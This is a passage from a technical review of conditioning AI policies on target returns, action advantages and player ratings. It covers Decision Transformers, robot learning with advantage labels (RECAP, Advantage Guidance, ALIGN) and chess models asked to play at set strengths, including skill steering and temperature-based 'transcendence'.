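If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the model achieves the return the user asked for. But even slight randomness can make the guarantee useless. With ten steps, a target that appears in 1% of episodes and one unexpected outcome per thousand actions, the formula allows a shortfall of 10.2, when the highest possible return is 10. This is an upper limit on the shortfall, so actual performance may be much better. The guarantee is also weaker for rarer targets.

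That is a problem because excellent episodes can be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, the rewarding action yields 1, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, the rewarding action yields 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time.

On the better branch, a return of 3 requires three rewarding actions in a row, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.1%. On the worse branch it requires six, which has a probability of 0.5⁶ = 1.6%. Given a target of 3, the model therefore chooses the worse branch about 94% of the time. It reliably chooses the better branch only when the target is too high for the worse one. In a 20-step task, that target must be above 10, a return that occurs in fewer than one episode in ten billion. A value-based method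 needs only enough examples of each action, not whole episodes of good actions.

They found the same weakness in trained networks. In one task, a point moves around a plane and gets a reward in a central goal area and a penalty in a ring around it. The training data came from random movement, so an episode that reached the goal usually spent even more time in the ring. Neither the Decision Transformer nor RvS learned to earn a positive return. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, because ordinary episodes then contained information about where to go.

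### Joining good parts of different episodes

Sometimes the data includes examples of each part of a task but no episode that completes all of it. Combining the parts is called stitching. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one group of episodes starts in room A. Half of these go to a hallway, where they always take the wrong door and earn nothing. A second group starts in room C, goes to the same hallway and takes the correct door, for a reward of 1. An agent that starts in room A should go to the hallway and take the correct door, but no recorded episode does this.

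A value-based method can work this out backwards. The correct door is worth 1, so being in the hallway is worth 1, and so is going there from room A. The return-conditioned model can't do this because no episode from room A earned 1, so for a target of 1 the formula divides zero by zero. With a target of 0, the model goes to the hallway half the time and then takes the wrong door.

A model that sees only the current state could succeed if the user raised the target to 1 in the hallway. This would not help an ideal Decision Transformer, because it also sees that the agent came from room A, and everyone who came from room A took the wrong door. The model uses the history to infer which group's behaviour to predict. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggested that this kind of inference is why history helps in Pong.

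Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with the moving point. In an easy version, some episodes moved up from the starting area without reaching the goal, and others began further along and did reach it. RvS, which doesn't use history, did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely and kept reproducing the first half of the data. In a harder version, they added episodes that went from the starting area in a different direction, and RvS failed too. It had succeeded in the easy version by following the most common behaviour until it reached a state where the target was useful.

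### Letting the model choose the target

To pick a target, a user needs to know what returns are possible, which is hard when one model plays many games. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) notes that a person has to set the target for a standard Decision Transformer. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) had the model predict the return instead. They trained one model with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games, using recordings of agents at every stage from beginner to expert.

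At each step, the model first computes a probability for every possible return, given the last four frames of play. The software then favours high returns by drawing a target according to the score

log P(R) + 10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

Returns in their system run from −20 to 100, so each additional 12 points multiplies a return's weight by about 2.7. If the model gives a return of 40 a probability of 20% and a return of 76 a probability of 0.5%, the weighting raises the higher return's odds against the lower one about 20 times, but the higher return is still only half as likely to become the target. The method therefore selects high returns but rarely implausible ones, and it can revise the target as the game goes on.

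The model reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the scores, compared with 101% for the training data. It beat ordinary cloning in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also trained smaller models on only the best tenth of the episodes. This improved cloning, but the Decision Transformer did better when trained on all the data, and it then also beat cloning trained on the best tenth. So selecting the best episodes doesn't explain the whole benefit here. However, the researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, and models specialized for a single game still did better.

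### Comparison with the best possible policy

Most of these tests compare methods with each other or with human players, so they don't measure how much better a policy could be. Rawat compared seven methods with the optimal policy in a simulated business simple enough for a computer to calculate that policy exactly. A shop has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods. It chooses one of ten prices each period, while demand varies partly at random, and it pays a penalty for each unsold item.

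Each method learned from 500 recorded episodes. RvS earned 97.0% of the optimal return, ordinary cloning 96.8%, the Decision Transformer 96.3% and CQL 92.6%. The behaviour policy already set sensible prices, so cloning had little to improve on. The difference between RvS and cloning is well within the margin of error, so asking for a high return brought no detectable benefit.

Rawat then made the recorded prices almost random by drawing nine in ten uniformly from all the prices. Cloning still earned at least 95% of the optimal return, because the model always chose the most common price in each situation, which was still a sensible one. The Decision Transformer and RvS fell to 86%. Rawat attributes this to a lack of recorded episodes near the requested return. Luck may also have contributed, since a shop can earn a high return with a poor price if enough customers come in.

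## Control policies asked for better-than-usual actions

A label on each action is less exposed to luck than a target for the whole episode if it compares the action with what usually happens in the same situation. That comparison is the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and following the behaviour policy from then on. V(s) is the average return from s when the behaviour policy also chooses the first action.

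In the earlier gambling example, V is 3.5, so the safe action (worth 6) has an advantage of +2.5 and the gamble (worth 1 on average) has an advantage of −2.5. The gamble's advantage is the same whether it wins or loses, so a model asked for a positive advantage takes the safe action, unlike one asked for a return of 10.

Subtracting V also removes the effect of luck that came before the action. A robot that starts with a badly tangled shirt will be slow however well it folds, so a label based on the episode's return would mark all its movements as poor. Advantage compares each movement only with other attempts from a similar tangle.

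These benefits depend on good value estimates, because the data contains individual outcomes, not averages. Judging the gamble by a single recorded win would give it an advantage of 10 − 3.5 = +6.5. A learned value function removes most of the effect of luck by averaging over many similar episodes. Advantage conditioning therefore needs the value estimates that Decision Transformers avoid, but only to label the data.

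### Learning from practice on real robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used advantage labels to train robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their system is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, then improved it with a method they call RECAP:

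1. The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a human operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success. Failure counts as a very large number of steps.
3. The software estimates the advantage of each action. It adds the text "Advantage: positive" if the estimate is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise.
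4. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with the label sometimes left out.
5. The robot goes back to work with "Advantage: positive" in every input.

The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step. If the value function predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80, the prediction has fallen by 20 in 10 steps, so the advantage is +10. If an arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt, the predicted number of remaining steps rises and the advantage is negative.

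Each action gets its own label, so clumsy and good attempts can both contain a mix of positive and negative actions, and the policy doesn't need to infer how skilled anyone was. The standard for a positive label rises with practice, because the value function is retrained on data that includes the better attempts. Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function estimates, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well.

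### How much the label contributed

On the espresso task and a varied laundry task, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the starting model and failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. But the starting model had learned only from demonstrations, so these gains combine the effects of the label, the new practice data and the human corrections.

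Corrections can't explain all of the improvement. In a simpler task with T-shirts and shorts, the robots completed 50% more items per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any corrections. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

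The robot's own practice helped too. In *π*0.6*, the conference version of the report, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only the demonstrations and corrections for the simpler laundry task, and it did worse than the full method. They add that the relative value of corrections and practice varies by task.

The best evidence for the label comes from a comparison with two other methods on the same laundry data. One gave more weight to high-advantage actions during training, and the other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both fell far short of RECAP and barely improved on the starting model. However, they began from a model whose earlier training had not used advantage labels, which may have hurt their results. The comparison also lacks the simplest control, a model trained to imitate the same data without the label.

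### Policies that ignore the request

Putting a label in the input doesn't ensure that a policy will use it. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, tested simple advantage-conditioned policies on 20 simulated robot tasks. They asked for low, medium and high advantages, then used the value function to estimate the advantage of the resulting actions. The estimated advantage hardly rose with the requested advantage, especially in long tasks, and high requests often produced actions well below the requested level. Asking for anything from half to three standard deviations above average made no real difference to success.

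To find the cause, Zhou and Levine examined the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error. They computed it once with the true advantage labels and once with random ones. The two gradients had a cosine similarity close to 1, which means they pointed in almost the same direction. The network was therefore learning almost the same thing as it would have from random labels.

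In their other test, they switched the request between the 10th and 90th percentile of advantage while keeping fixed the random noise from which these policies generate each action. This changed the actions less than half as much as changing only the noise did, measured by squared distance.

The training data makes this failure more likely. A state such as "gripper above the cube" already predicts most of the recorded action, so a network can eliminate most of its error without using the label. The data also rarely includes two actions from exactly the same state, one better than the other, so it provides little direct evidence of how a higher advantage should change the action. Tanaka and colleagues found a similar problem in Decision Transformers, which sometimes gave little attention to their target return. A larger transformer didn't solve the problem here. Its actions varied more with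 the requested advantage, but its gradients still hardly depended on the labels and its success rate was slightly lower.

Zhou and Levine made two changes to the training. They split the policy into a network that imitates the data without any label and a second network that learns only the correction for a given advantage. They also sampled seven extra actions from the imitation network for each recorded state, estimated their advantages and trained on those as well. This gave the second network examples of actions of different quality in the same state. Each change made the policy more responsive and more successful, and combining them worked best.

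The extra actions have no recorded outcomes, however, so their labels come entirely from the value function. If the value function overrates a bad action, the policy learns to produce that action when asked for a good one.

### Why a fixed request discourages the best actions

Even a policy that follows its request perfectly has a weakness. If the user asks for an advantage of 2, an action with an advantage of 4 is as poor a match as one with an advantage of 0. Zhou and Levine derive this by treating the label y as the true advantage A plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If π̂(a | s) is the policy that imitates the data, Bayes' rule gives

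π(a | s, y) ∝ π̂(a | s) × exp(−(y − A)² / 2σ²)

The last factor is largest when A equals y and shrinks on both sides.

A common way to strengthen a condition is *classifier-free guidance*, which compares a model's predictions with and without the condition and amplifies the difference. With guidance strength w, the policy samples from

log π̂ + w × (log π(a | s, y) − log π̂) = log π̂ − w(y − A)² / 2σ² + constant

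A strength of 1 is the same as asking for the number without any added guidance. A higher strength makes the policy match the requested number more strictly, which is the wrong goal if the user wants the best action available.

Zhou and Levine instead compare two requests, a high one y₊ and a low one y₋. They call this *contrastive guidance*. When they subtract one prediction from the other, the A² terms cancel:

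log π(a | s, y₊) − log π(a | s, y₋) = (y₊ − y₋)A / σ² + constant

What remains rises steadily with A and has no peak. Adding w times this difference to the imitation policy gives

π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) × exp(A / β), where β = σ² / (w(y₊ − y₋))

This is the policy with the highest value of

average advantage − β × KL(π, π̂)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy departs from the imitation policy. A smaller β lets the policy depart further to achieve higher advantage.

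Suppose that in some state the imitation policy fumbles 30% of the time (advantage −2), makes an ordinary movement 45% (0), a good one 20% (+2) and an excellent one 5% (+4). The table shows what a perfectly trained policy would do with σ = 1. The contrastive rows use requests of +1 and −1.

| Request | Fumble | Ordinary | Good | Excellent | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 45% | 20% | 5% | 0 |
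| "Positive" label for anything above 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | +2.4 |
| Advantage of +2 | 0% | 23% | 75% | 3% | +1.6 |
| Advantage of +2, guidance strength 3 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.1% | +2.0 |
| Contrastive guidance, strength 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 31% | 58% | +2.9 |
| Contrastive guidance, strength 1 | 0% | 0.3% | 7% | 93% | +3.9 |

Asking for +2 makes excellent movements rarer than with no request, and stronger guidance almost eliminates them. A user could ask for +4 instead, but would have to know that +4 is possible in this state. A request beyond anything in the training data can produce bad actions.

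The positive label works fairly well without any such knowledge, but it doesn't separate good movements from excellent ones. If every action above zero gets the same label, amplifying that label leaves the ratio between good and excellent movements at four to one.

The formula predicts the direction in which contrastive guidance pushes actions more reliably than the size of the push. On some tasks, Zhou and Levine used a strength of 1, requests of +1 and −1, and label noise of 0.1 standard deviations. With these settings, the formula implies that guidance makes an action one standard deviation better about e²⁰⁰ times more likely relative to the alternative. No trained network responds that sharply. The method also worked without label noise, a case the derivation excludes. The derivation is also only approximate for their policy, which builds each action from noise in ten small steps. They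 had to tune the strength for each group of tasks, and performance usually declined when it was too high.

### Results on 26 simulated tasks

Zhou and Levine tested the full method, Advantage Guidance, on the original 20 tasks and six more. The data for the 20 tasks came from scripts that pursued random goals, while the data for the other six came mostly from near-expert demonstrations. All methods used the same value function, and each result is an average over ten training runs.

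One rival, CFGRL, a 2025 method by Frans and colleagues, applies classifier-free guidance to a yes-or-no label for positive advantage, much like RECAP's label. Frans and colleagues had shown that this improves a policy if better actions are more likely to get the label. Another rival, EDP, trains the policy directly to choose actions with high estimates from the value function. It had the best overall average of the older methods in the main comparison. The table shows success rates, and the overall average is calculated from each group's results.

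| Tasks | Simple advantage request | CFGRL | EDP | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5) | 91.8% | 84.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Two cubes (5) | 2.5% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Scene (5) | 91.5% | 92.9% | 73.8% | 86.0% |
| 3×3 puzzle (5) | 2.9% | 1.5% | 63.8% | 79.3% |
| One block, demonstrations (1) | 73.5% | 77.9% | 79.5% | 95.9% |
| Two blocks, demonstrations (2) | 61.8% | 76.5% | 84.0% | 91.4% |
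| Chamber, demonstrations (3) | 46.3% | 61.8% | 54.6% | 73.3% |
| All 26 | 49% | 51% | 62% | 71% |

Advantage Guidance leads CFGRL by 20 points overall, but the five puzzle tasks account for about three-quarters of that lead. On the other 21 tasks the average lead is about six points, and CFGRL does better on the scene tasks. Zhou and Levine attribute CFGRL's weaker results to its yes-or-no label, which discards information about how good an action is.

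Zhou and Levine compared contrastive guidance, classifier-free guidance and a plain request for a high advantage, all on policies trained with their new method. On the 20 tasks with varied data, the three worked about equally well, so most of the improvement there came from the training method, which gets the policy to respond to its label. On the six demonstration tasks, contrastive guidance did clearly better. Expert demonstrations cover a narrow range of actions, so it is easier to ask for an advantage outside the data.

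A simpler way to get better-than-usual actions is to sample several from the imitation policy and carry out the one with the highest estimated value. With enough samples, this slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on the 20 tasks with varied data, but it required much more computation. It did worse on the demonstration tasks. For varied data, the advantage label therefore mostly saves computation, since the value function could be used to select actions at the time of use instead.

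### Where the label enters the network

RECAP writes its label into the text input, so the label passes through the model's language and vision layers before it can affect movement. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALIGN* that much of the label's influence is lost in those layers. They instead feed the label directly into every layer of the part of the network that produces movements.

They also made the label differently, by training a classifier on pairs of images from smooth demonstrations to recognize whether the second image came more than 30 frames after the first. The classifier labels a moment in a messier recording as positive if the scene seems to have moved forward over the previous 50 frames. This measures progress on the task, which is only a rough substitute for advantage.

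Wang and colleagues ran each policy 30 times on each of two real-robot tasks. The training data for each task combined 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 in which the operator deliberately made mistakes and recovered.

| Training method | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| All data, no labels | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style labels in the text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's labels in the text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
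| ALIGN's labels in every movement layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The first two rows provide the control comparison that the RECAP report lacks, although with a different robot and far less data. Adding a RECAP-style label to the text made no difference to bowl stacking but raised key-hanging successes from one in 30 to eight in 30. The effect of moving the label from the text to the movement layers is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap on both tasks.

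A separate experiment suggests that the weak influence of text isn't specific to advantage. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on three tasks and told it in text which one to do. Its success rate was 0% on two tasks and 26.7% on the third. When they also fed the task's identity into the movement layers, success rose to between 50% and 80%.

They also compared labelling with deletion on a task in which a robot opens a wardrobe door. Imitating all the data gave a success rate of 34%. Deleting the moments that the classifier judged negative, only 5.7% of the data, raised the rate to 76%, while training on everything with ALIGN's labels gave 86%. With 50 attempts per method, the difference between 76% and 86% could be chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not imitating a small number of bad moments, which deletion also achieves.

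### A competition winner with strong guidance

The winning entry in the RoboEval challenge, whose organizers announced the results in November 2026, also used advantage labels. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the entry, a single policy for eight simulated tasks with two robot arms. The score rewards success and penalizes collisions, jerky motion and long paths. On 1,000 new starting positions per task, the policy succeeded 99.3% of the time and scored 0.988 out of 1.

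The policy receives the positive label both as an input token and in its movement layers, and classifier-free guidance then amplifies the label's effect. An automated search over the range 1 to 10 chose a guidance strength for each task, with results between 2.5 and 9.4. Amin and colleagues had avoided strong guidance because it can push a robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. Larchenko's system used strong guidance and still had near-perfect scores for smoothness and safety on most tasks, though only in simulation.

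Larchenko's labelling rule may explain part of the benefit. During training, an action with an advantage of 0 had a 50% chance of carrying the positive label, and an action two standard deviations above average had a 90% chance. Conditioning on the positive label alone therefore makes the better action 1.8 times as likely relative to the average one. In theory, a guidance strength of 5 raises that factor to 1.8⁵, or about 19.

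Larchenko used several other methods alongside the label, so the final score doesn't show how much the label contributed. Training sampled high-advantage actions more often, and the finished policy chose from two to six candidate movements at a time, carrying out the one with the best predicted result.

Practice with advantage labels raised the score to 0.85 in about two days, but the policy also needed new demonstrations because some tasks required strategies that the human demonstrators had hardly ever used. In one task, the robot gets full marks only if it holds two blocks in the air at once, which happened in just one of 141 demonstrations. Larchenko wrote programs that used the exact positions of the objects to generate complete demonstrations, and trained the policy on those too.

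## Chess models asked to play at a given strength

A chess rating labels the author's skill directly because it describes the player, unlike the labels in the last two sections, which describe an episode or an action. The free chess site Lichess has published 7.95 billion games with the players' ratings, according to Badanin's *CHSM8* (2026). Researchers can also rate a model by matching it against rated opponents, then compare that rating with the one they requested. They can't make the same comparison when they ask a model for "high-quality code".

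The Elo system turns a rating difference into a prediction. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of tournament chess, gives the formula for player A's expected score against player B, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 0.76 points per game. Only the difference between two ratings affects this prediction, so the same player can have different ratings on Lichess, in tournaments and on a chess engine's scale. Lichess uses a related system called Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is (*Mixture of Masters*, 2026). Comparisons of strength between studies are therefore rough.

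### A model that learned to estimate skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games written as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned to predict the next character and received no ratings, rules or picture of the board. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

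Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of the model's activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next). The probe used activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time. A probe trained on a network with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, because even an untrained network passes on some clues from the text. Training on the games accounted for the other 21 percentage points.

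The probe's task was fairly easy because it excluded players with mid-range ratings. When Karvonen used a probe to predict exact ratings, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the estimate of skill affects the moves, Karvonen altered it with a *skill vector*:

1. Run the model on 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games, and record its activations between turns 25 and 35.
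2. Average the activations for each group and subtract the low-skill average from the high-skill average. At each layer, the result is a list of 512 numbers.
3. While the model plays, add a multiple of this vector to its activations at several layers, for every character of the game.

The activations x become x + αv, where v is the skill vector and α sets the strength and direction of the change. A positive α should produce stronger play and a negative α weaker play. If α is too large, the model writes illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen kept it small enough for over 98% of moves to stay legal.

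Each version of the model played 5,000 games against the engine Stockfish at its weakest level, roughly 1300 Elo. In a second set of games, play began after 20 random moves. The table shows the 16-layer model's win rate, with draws counted as half a win. The brackets give the rating difference from Stockfish that each result implies under the Elo formula.

| Start of the game | Unmodified | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
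|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% (+144) | 72.3% (+167) | 11.9% (−348) |
| 20 random moves | 16.7% (−279) | 43.2% (−48) | 5.9% (−481) |

The drop after subtracting the vector is large but weak evidence, because many ways of disturbing a network would make it play worse. An improvement is much harder to produce by accident. The vector is the same for every position, so it contains no information about which move is good in a particular one. The 231 Elo points it added after random openings must come mostly from ability the model already had and wasn't using.

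On normal boards the vector added only 23 points. Karvonen's explanation is that the training games had an average rating of 1690, so the model was already predicting players stronger than itself, and asking for even better ones could hardly help.

### Did the random moves make the model expect weak players?

Good players don't open with 20 random moves, so a good predictor should predict bad moves next. Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This supports the explanation, but the probe has only two possible outputs and was trained on real games, so its output on games this unusual may not mean much.

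The smaller model provides some further evidence that the models play badly after random openings partly because they are predicting weak players. On normal boards, the 8-layer model won 49.6% of its games, which puts it almost 150 Elo points below the 16-layer model. After random openings, the 8-layer model won 15.7% and the 16-layer model won 16.7%. Two models that both predict weak players should play about equally badly, whatever their ability. If the only problem were unfamiliar positions, we would expect the stronger model to keep more of its lead. The vector also restored more strength to the larger model (231 points) than to the smaller one (155 points). However, this compares only two models.

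Unfamiliar positions could still explain part of the drop, because these models have to reconstruct the board from the list of moves and can get it wrong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used an adversary to choose legal move sequences that would lead chess models to break the rules, and found that the rules the models had learned were often unsound. Random openings may cause similar errors.

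In a blog post about the experiment, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen acknowledges that the vector restored only about half of the lost performance. Karvonen couldn't tell whether the other half was missing because the model generalizes poorly or because adding a vector is a crude method. The vector may have restored more than half, though. After 20 random moves, some positions are already won or lost, which pulls any player's win rate towards 50%, so the model might not have won 69.6% of games from there even with its full ability.

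The vector may also represent more than skill. Strong players' games differ from weak players' games in their openings and in how orderly the pieces look, so adding the vector could partly cancel the model's reaction to a messy board. A cleaner test would keep the board the same and change only the history, for example by having both players waste several moves bringing their knights out and back. If the model then played worse than it does from the same position without the wasted moves, the position couldn't be the reason.

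### Asking for a rating

Allie, a chess model with 355 million parameters, takes both players' ratings as input. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million fast Lichess games, chosen so that all skill levels were about equally common. They put two tokens in front of each game, one for each player's rating.

A separate token for every rating would have had two drawbacks. Each token would appear in few games, and nothing would tell the model that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. They therefore trained just two sets of numbers, e_weak for a rating of 500 and e_strong for 3000, and mixed them for a player rated k:

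e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 1750 is an equal mixture, while a rating of 2500 is one-fifth weak and four-fifths strong.

In a Lichess test of whether strength followed the request, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against several versions of Allie and a rival called Maia. In the versions below, Allie received its opponent's rating as its own, so a perfectly calibrated model would match the rating of whoever it played. Maia is a set of nine networks, each trained on players in one rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each game used the network whose band was closest to the opponent's rating.

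| Model | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, no search | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, fixed search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Without search, Allie played close to the requested rating at the lowest setting but fell 364 points short at the highest. Its strength rose by about 1,000 points as the requested rating rose by 1,400. At the highest setting, Allie was no stronger than Maia, whose best network was trained on games by players rated around 1900, so requesting the highest ratings seems to have added little strength.

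The shortfall is partly due to random sampling. In another version, Allie always received a rating of 2500 and played its most probable move instead of sampling one. This version reached 2260 against the strongest opponents, which is 124 points higher but still 240 short of 2500.

Search closed the rest of the gap. Before each move, the software explored an average of 50 continuations, using Allie's move probabilities to choose promising lines and its prediction of the winner to judge them. The adaptive version explored the same number on average, but more in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think for longer. This change alone raised its strength at the top of the range from 2318 to 2528.

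Allie learned chess only from human games, not from an engine, and its adaptive version reached grandmaster level. Strong players calculate several moves ahead. A network that imitates them in a single pass has to choose a move without that calculation, and conditioning it on a grandmaster label doesn't supply it.

Networks can exceed this limit without search, however. Badanin cites one with 270 million parameters, smaller than Allie, that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves and reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess. Networks seem to learn less from human moves than from engine evaluations, because a game record shows only the move the player chose, not how good the alternatives were.

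Training on games by stronger players has the same limitation. Badanin first trained a model on games by players rated at least 1800, and it reached 1837 on Stockfish's scale. Further training with the minimum raised by 400 points, to 2200, improved the model by about 50 points, to 1890.

One person who played Allie without search commented that it got weaker as it was losing, "just like a human". A model would behave this way if it inferred its skill level from its own bad moves, as in the running-sum experiment. But lost positions are also harder to play, and this is a single comment from someone who knew the opponent was a bot.

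### Ratings written as text

Ratings can also appear as ordinary text. Game files usually begin with a header that gives the players' names and ratings, so a language model trained on these files could learn how ratings relate to play. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on 17.5 million Lichess games, 440,000 professional games, 3 million games between engines, and chess books, blogs and forums. They then prompted the model for moves at different ratings and scored each move by how often it had led to a win in their data.

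| Stated rating | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 |

Each score has a margin of about one point, so the stated rating made no detectable difference. Feng and colleagues suggest the model learned an average way of playing and used it for every rating, because training put too little emphasis on the header. The same thing happened to the robot policies that ignored their advantage labels. The earlier moves in a chess file already help to predict the next one, and the rating is a few digits at the top.

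Differences in training data could explain why Allie responded and ChessGPT didn't. Allie's training games were spread evenly over the ratings, while most of ChessGPT's Lichess players were rated between 1000 and 2000. The move score may also be too coarse to show an effect. Random moves score about 50, so the model's advantage over random play was only nine or ten points.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, May 2026) takes requests in everyday language, such as a description of a player with a certain rating who favours a certain opening. Siu and Istead froze the parameters of a strong existing chess network, then added a language model that processes the request and a branch that uses it to adjust the network's calculations at each layer. They trained UniMaia on human games with descriptions generated from more than 2,000 templates.

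UniMaia's move probabilities generally changed smoothly as the requested rating rose, which suggests that it had learned a continuous scale of strength. At ratings far below those in the training data, its play partly reverted to a stronger level. Lichess ratings had a minimum of 600 for most of the period covered, so the model had no examples of weaker play, and its moves probably reflected the frozen network's own strength. Decision Transformers also become unreliable when the target return lies outside the training data, usually because it is too high.

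Small changes in wording could noticeably alter UniMaia's moves, especially for unusual requests. When the wording of requests varied, its most probable move matched the human's 55.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for Allie, which can't read the text. When ratings were given in a fixed format, Allie was slightly better on fast games, at 56.4% to 55.5%. Siu and Istead measured only how often UniMaia matched recorded moves. They didn't have it play any games, so its strength when asked to play like a 1200 or a 2400 player is unknown. A model that often matches strong players' moves can still lose to them through an occasional blunder.

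Badanin's model CHSM8, from October 2026, follows descriptions of style, such as a request to attack the king at all costs. It tends to play worse under that request. Badanin warns that we can't tell from this drop whether the model is sacrificing pieces as asked or playing badly. A change in style can therefore look like a change in skill, even in a game with an exact measure of strength.

### Playing better than everyone in the data

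In all these cases the model plays at or below the level of the players it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can also play better than any of them. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games from 2023, limiting the players to those rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models learned from the moves and results, without ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels.

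Temperature was the decisive setting. It controls how the software picks a move from the model's probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at a temperature near zero the software almost always picks the most probable move.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded the best players in its data. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't exceed 1500 at any temperature.

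An example shows why temperature matters. Suppose three players contributed equally to the data, and in a certain position each plays the good move 40% of the time and a favourite mistake the other 60%. If the three mistakes are different, a model that can't tell the players apart gives the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. If all three players make the same mistake, the model gives that mistake 60%.

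| Temperature | Chance of the good move, different mistakes | Chance of the good move, same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2% |

Lowering a chess model's sampling temperature works like a vote among the players it learned from, because it shifts probability toward their most common move. Even in a position that every player gets wrong more often than right, the good move can be the most common one if the mistakes are split among several other moves. If the players tend to make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model almost certain to repeat it.

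Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player it was trained on when every player is equally likely to have produced each example. At temperature 1, the model's average result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. The same limit kept the bug rate above 5% in the earlier example with three types of programmer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that a model trained on only one player can outperform that player at low temperature if the player's mistakes are scattered at random over all the possible moves, because no single mistake is then common.

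The vote can conflict with skill inference. If the history of a game reveals which of the three players is moving, a good predictor assigns 60% probability to that player's usual mistake, and sampling at a low temperature then picks that mistake nearly every time. The model in the example plays better because it can't tell which player is moving.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues examined 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions. We would expect this if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders.

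They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. Players rated up to 1000 choose more varied moves in common positions than players rated up to 1500, so the higher level has fewer scattered mistakes to average away. This explanation fits the example, but they could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middlegame.

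Network size could also explain the result. All three models levelled off near 1500, and Karvonen's model, also with 50 million parameters, played at roughly 1500 after training on stronger players. Perhaps a network this small that reads only a list of moves can't play much better. Training a larger model on the same players would help separate the two explanations. If variety is the limit, the larger model should also stop near 1500.

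Outside chess, low temperature also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. But the good move in the example was already the most common one, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

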